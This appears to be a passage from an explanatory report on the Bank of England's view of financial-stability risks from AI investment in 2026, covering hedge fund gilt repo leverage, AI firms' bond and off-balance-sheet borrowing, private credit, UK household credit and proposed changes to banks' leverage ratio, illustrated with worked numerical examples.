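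Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025) reported that hedge funds' leveraged activity in gilt repo had reached a record of nearly £100 billion. A small number of mostly US-managed funds accounted for much of it, and they relied on renewing their loans frequently. On the terms in the example, raising £500 million from these positions would mean selling £25 billion of gilts. The funds would also close their futures contracts, so yields might rise less than they would from the gilt sales alone. But the gap between bond and futures prices would widen, causing losses at other funds with the same trade.

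The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, estimates that hedge funds' repo borrowing worldwide has reached almost $3 trillion, about 25% of their assets. A task force chaired by Andrew Bailey was due to report by mid-2026 on gaps in the data about these trades but missed the deadline.

There is no good evidence that share losses caused much selling of government bonds in July. Hedge funds' selling did worsen moves in government bonds on two other occasions in 2026. According to the Bank of England, it amplified swings in gilt yields during the most volatile period after war began in the Middle East. Later in the year it also contributed to a rise in French yields. These episodes show that funds sell bonds under pressure. But a war and French politics had unsettled those markets, so the episodes don't show that losses on AI shares would be enough to cause such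 selling.

The French trouble had little effect on gilts. The Bank of England found in November that the gap between buying and selling prices for gilts had stayed within its usual range, and that the repo market had worked well. Hedge funds' net repo borrowing had fallen somewhat since July, though their leverage was still high by past standards.

Government bonds normally cushion a fall in shares. When investors worry about growth, many buy bonds, which raises bond prices and gives leveraged funds a gain to offset their losses. A fall is more dangerous if shares and bonds drop together, perhaps because of inflation or doubts about government finances. If repo lenders also refused to renew their loans, or charged far more for them, funds would have to sell assets while prices were falling. The Bank has warned of "a feedback loop of further forced selling", according to City AM's *Bank of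 England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*.

The Bank had to step into the gilt market in 2022, when pension funds' leveraged strategies forced them to sell. Its officials think the market has become sturdier since, partly because regulators made those strategies safer. In November 2026 the Bank was also preparing changes to the gilt repo market to limit the risks from hedge fund trading, according to Hedgeweek's *BoE targets hedge fund leverage with proposed gilt repo reforms*. The funds object that the changes could have unintended consequences, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund industry warns BoE repo reforms could increase market stress*. They have an interest in keeping their borrowing cheap, but their objection has some merit, because governments with a lot of debt to sell need buyers and hedge funds are important ones.

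### AI companies' debt

The Bank has published several figures for AI borrowing. They look inconsistent because the one that covers the longest period is the smallest.

| Amount | Whose debt | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | AI companies and related businesses worldwide | Debt issued from January to early September 2026 |
| Over $305 billion | Hyperscalers only | Bonds issued in the whole of 2026 (an estimate) |
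| Over $4 trillion | Hyperscalers only | All debts and off-balance-sheet commitments still outstanding |

The first two figures measure new borrowing over a period. If hyperscalers sold bonds at an even pace, they would have issued about $210 billion by early September. The remaining $240 billion or so of the $450 billion would then have come from other companies, such as chipmakers and data-centre operators, or from forms of debt other than bonds. So the hyperscalers, which can best afford to borrow, may have accounted for less than half of the total.

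Dina described the $450 billion as the amount of debt issued to finance AI investment. This is the better reading, because the Bank compared the figure with the amount for all of 2025. Oral (2026), in *İngiltere Merkez Bankası'ndan AI ve borç uyarısı*, described it as the level that this debt had reached, which sounds like the total outstanding. That total must be higher, since companies still owe most of what they borrowed in earlier years.

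The hyperscalers' $305 billion is more than double their bond sales in 2025 and around 8% of all bonds that companies with good credit ratings will issue in 2026, Dow Jones reported. If bonds from chipmakers and data-centre operators are included, the industry is borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, including the UK. The ECB also discussed big technology companies' growing presence in the market for bonds in euros in its November review. Investors who own no AI shares may therefore have lent to AI companies through an ordinary bond fund.

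These companies could still borrow in the debt markets after the July fall, and the Bank expects their financing needs to increase further in 2027. A company with long-term debt starts to have trouble when it needs to raise new money.

Suppose a data-centre operator earns $900 million a year in rent after its running costs and owes $10 billion at 7% interest. After paying $700 million in interest, it has $200 million left. If the loan comes due when lenders are nervous and the operator can only borrow again at 10%, its interest rises to $1 billion a year and the rent no longer covers it. Microsoft could respond to a similar rise by building less, but a company that owns a single half-finished data centre could not.

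In June the committee listed three assumptions that could prove wrong and hurt the lenders: how much computing customers would want, whether data centres would get power on time, and how quickly the buildings and chips would lose value. None of them proved wrong in July. Investors sold the shares because they had doubts about the future, while rents and interest payments continued.

#### Debts that are hard to see

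The $4 trillion is more than 13 times the hyperscalers' bond sales for 2026, and much of it may not be conventional debt. A cloud company often arranges for a separate company set up for one project (a special purpose vehicle) to borrow the money and own the data centre. The cloud company then supports the project through a lease, a purchase agreement or a guarantee.

For example, a financing vehicle borrows $10 billion to build a data centre. A cloud company leases it for five years and promises the lenders that the data centre will be worth at least $6 billion when the lease ends. The company owes nothing on that promise if AI demand stays strong, but it owes $2 billion if demand is weak and the data centre is worth only $4 billion. By then, the company's other AI projects are probably doing badly too.

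Such deals spread the cost and give lenders a claim on a building, so they aren't necessarily reckless. But outsiders can't easily tell how much a company would owe if AI revenue fell short of expectations. In its November report, the Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

#### Suppliers that finance their customers

Circular deals make AI revenue hard to judge, but the main problem for the financial system is that one failure can cause several losses. Suppose a chipmaker invests $4 billion in an AI developer and guarantees $3 billion of its loans, and the developer uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses a customer, its investment and up to $3 billion on the guarantee. If it had instead sold the chips for cash to an unconnected buyer that later failed, it would lose only future orders.

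The links can also spread trouble in the other direction. If a chip supplier's share price falls, it can raise less money by selling new shares and may invest less in the developers that buy its chips. Unless they find money elsewhere, developers that spend more than they earn then have to order fewer chips, which hurts the supplier again.

The July fall hardly tested these arrangements, because Nvidia's sales kept growing and the fall was short enough that developers didn't have to raise most of their money during it. A fall lasting a year would be a much better test.

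#### Private credit

AI companies have been borrowing more, including through private credit, which means loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. Several of these funds were already under strain before July. Many investors had asked for their money back, and some funds had limited withdrawals.

Banks have lent to the funds and to the companies the funds back. City AM's *Growing threats to UK financial stability* cites an official estimate of £173 billion for UK banks' exposure. Most of this appears unrelated to AI. If a tenth were related and the banks lost a fifth of that, they would lose about £3.5 billion, which they could probably cover from earnings, given how profitable they were in 2026. The larger danger is that a fall in AI shares would make lenders doubt private credit in general, so that sound borrowers also struggled to renew their loans.

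The Bank is studying this with banks and investment funds in an exercise based on a severe global downturn. The aim is to find out how each firm would respond and whether their combined responses would make matters worse. This is a sensible way to look for hidden links between firms, because a firm's own stress test usually takes other firms' behaviour as given.

### Weaker growth and government borrowing

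As the committee warned in June, lower hopes for AI profits could also lower growth forecasts and push up governments' borrowing costs. Economists usually measure a government's debt against the size of its economy. Leaving aside any new deficit before interest payments, the ratio changes like this:

next year's debt ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate)

If debt equals 100% of the economy, and the average interest rate and the economy's growth rate are both 4% including inflation, the ratio of debt to the economy stays at 100%. If growth falls to 3.5%, the ratio rises to about 100.5% after a year. If lenders' worries also push the average interest rate up to 4.5%, it rises to about 101%. To prevent that increase, the government would have to find spending cuts or extra taxes worth 1% of the economy every year, or roughly £30 billion for an economy the size of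 Britain's.

Higher yields raise governments' interest costs slowly, because they affect only new debt and debt that comes due. But governments have been issuing more short-term debt, so their costs now rise sooner than they used to.

July's rise in yields had other causes, since it continued while chip shares recovered. The Bank found in November that gilt yields had risen since the summer mainly because energy prices and fairly strong growth had led investors to expect higher interest rates from the Bank. Politics and the public finances had played a larger part in France.

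There is also good reason to think a collapse in AI spending would lower interest rates. The Bank suspects that the AI build-out is pushing up rates around the world because companies are competing for so much capital. That pressure would ease if they stopped building, and central banks could also cut rates if growth slowed. Governments would probably be worse off only if high inflation stopped central banks from cutting, or if investors already doubted a particular country's finances. Both conditions were plausible in November 2026, when energy prices were high and investors already doubted several governments' finances.

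Some of the loss of growth would fall directly on Britain. Bailey said in November that AI investment was helping the UK economy hold up better than expected, especially in business services, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*.

### Credit for UK households and firms

A crisis in AI shares would affect most people in Britain mainly through the cost and availability of loans. If the interest rate on a £200,000 mortgage with 25 years left rises from 5% to 5.5%, the monthly payment goes up by about £59.

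About 6.5 million households were already likely to see their mortgage payments rise over the following three years, by a median of £100 a month, according to Bank figures in a Hong Kong report, now財經's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026). About one million of them had last refinanced before interest rates began to rise in 2022 and faced a median increase of about £200 a month in the next year. These increases had little to do with AI shares, but they would leave households less able to afford a further rise.

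Households and companies as a whole had low debts by historical standards when the committee met in June, and it thought only a severe shock would bring their repayment burdens close to earlier peaks. Low-income households were more vulnerable, as were smaller and heavily indebted companies, particularly those that depended on private credit. Even a company with a sound business could lose its lender if that lender's AI loans in the US went bad.

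The committee also found in June that banks were still lending and showed no sign of holding back to protect their capital. It had seen little evidence that AI companies were crowding out other borrowers. Higher interest rates are a milder form of crowding out, in which firms can still borrow but pay more. A fall in AI shares would cause a real shortage of credit only if banks lost enough money to start rationing loans, and nothing in July came close to causing losses that large.

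### Resilient, or not yet tested?

In its November report, the Bank judged that spillovers between markets had been limited, although some price moves had been amplified. There is a fairly strong case for taking this as good news, because the system had coped with the July fall, higher energy prices, the rise in French yields and another drop in AI shares. In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value, nearly twice what the SOX's companies had lost in all of July.

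Other markets also stayed calm through that second drop, which adds to the evidence of limited spillover. According to prices in Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026), the S&P 500 was about 5% lower on 26 November than on 3 November, while the FTSE 100 was only 0.3% lower.

A sceptic could argue that both falls were poor tests of how a larger one would spread. Prices partly rebounded within days or weeks, so few borrowers had to refinance while markets were weak. The credit market stayed open throughout. In July the S&P 500 barely fell, and a rich buyer took over the shares of the most prominent fund in trouble. The Bank warned in November that in a more severe shock, losses on shares could force investors to sell government bonds and other assets. IBTimes UK's *AI Has Delivered 'Zero Payoff' Outside Big Tech* (2026) reported that the International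 Monetary Fund had given a similar warning in October.

The evidence suggests that the financial system can withstand a steep fall in one group of shares, even one of 30–40%. The evidence is much weaker for a fall in shares and credit together, which was the committee's main worry in September. The Bank's stress tests provide partial evidence on this, because they suggest that British banks could survive a much worse recession than anyone was forecasting. But those tests are better at measuring losses on ordinary loans than at predicting what hedge funds and private lenders will do in a panic. AI debt is also growing so fast that even recent months of calm only show how the system copes with less of it than exists now.

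### Would looser rules for banks add to the danger?

The June Record describes the committee's plan to loosen the leverage ratio, which limits a bank's assets relative to its capital, in enough detail to work through an example. The bank in this example lends only in the UK. Under the separate rules that weight assets by risk, it has to meet a 2% systemic buffer, an extra requirement for banks whose failure would cause widespread damage.

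| Part of the leverage requirement | Existing rules | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 3.25% | 3.00% |
| General buffer, which the FPC could cut in a crisis | none | 0.25% |
| Systemic buffer (35% of the risk-weighted one, rising to 50%) | 0.70% | 1.00% |
| Countercyclical buffer (35% of the risk-weighted one) | 0.70% | none |
| Total | 4.65% | 4.25% |

With £40 billion of capital, this bank could hold about £860 billion of assets under the existing rules and £941 billion under the new ones. The effect differs from bank to bank, but after allowing for its stress tests, the Bank of England expected the ratio that large UK banks need to maintain to fall by about 0.2 percentage points overall. A cut from 4.2% to 4.0%, for instance, lets a bank hold 5% more assets with the same capital, which matches the committee's estimate for banks with large market businesses.

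The committee reasoned partly that the existing rule was an accident. When it raised the normal level of the countercyclical buffer from 1% to 2% in 2019, it adjusted the risk-weighted rules to keep banks' overall requirements about the same, but did not make a similar adjustment to the leverage ratio. The buffer also depends on where a bank lends to households and businesses, although many of the banks it affects mainly serve financial markets. Replacing it with one that the committee can release in a crisis would help banks keep lending and trading when this is most needed. The new systemic buffer would also match international standards.

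Some members worried in June that the plan would increase borrowing in financial markets. Most thought the increase would be fairly small and outweighed by the benefits, and that other tools, especially the work on gilt repo, would deal with it better. At the July press conference, Ben Martin of The Times asked Bailey how he would answer the criticism that the Bank was sowing the seeds of another financial crisis (Bank of England, *FSR press conference transcript July 2026*, 2026).

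By September the committee had become more concerned about the changes. It judged that banks' leverage would increase meaningfully if they used all the extra capacity, Financial News reported. Besides increasing hedge funds' borrowing and the risk of sharp falls in shares, the changes could lead to losses at the prime brokers. The Bank still planned to consult on the changes.

The gilt repo reforms might limit how much hedge funds borrow to buy government bonds, but the September assessment was about borrowing to buy shares. Limiting that borrowing would need a separate safeguard, such as requiring prime brokers to demand more collateral for volatile or widely held shares.

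The expected benefit to gilt trading is also in doubt. An industry panel thought the market would need other kinds of help, according to *UK leverage ratio relief may not boost gilts intermediation* (Alexander, 2026). Banks tend to use extra capacity where it earns the most, and in the autumn of 2026 lending to hedge funds was bringing in record revenue. Unless the consultation leads to some restriction, much of the new capacity could finance the same kind of trades that went wrong in July.
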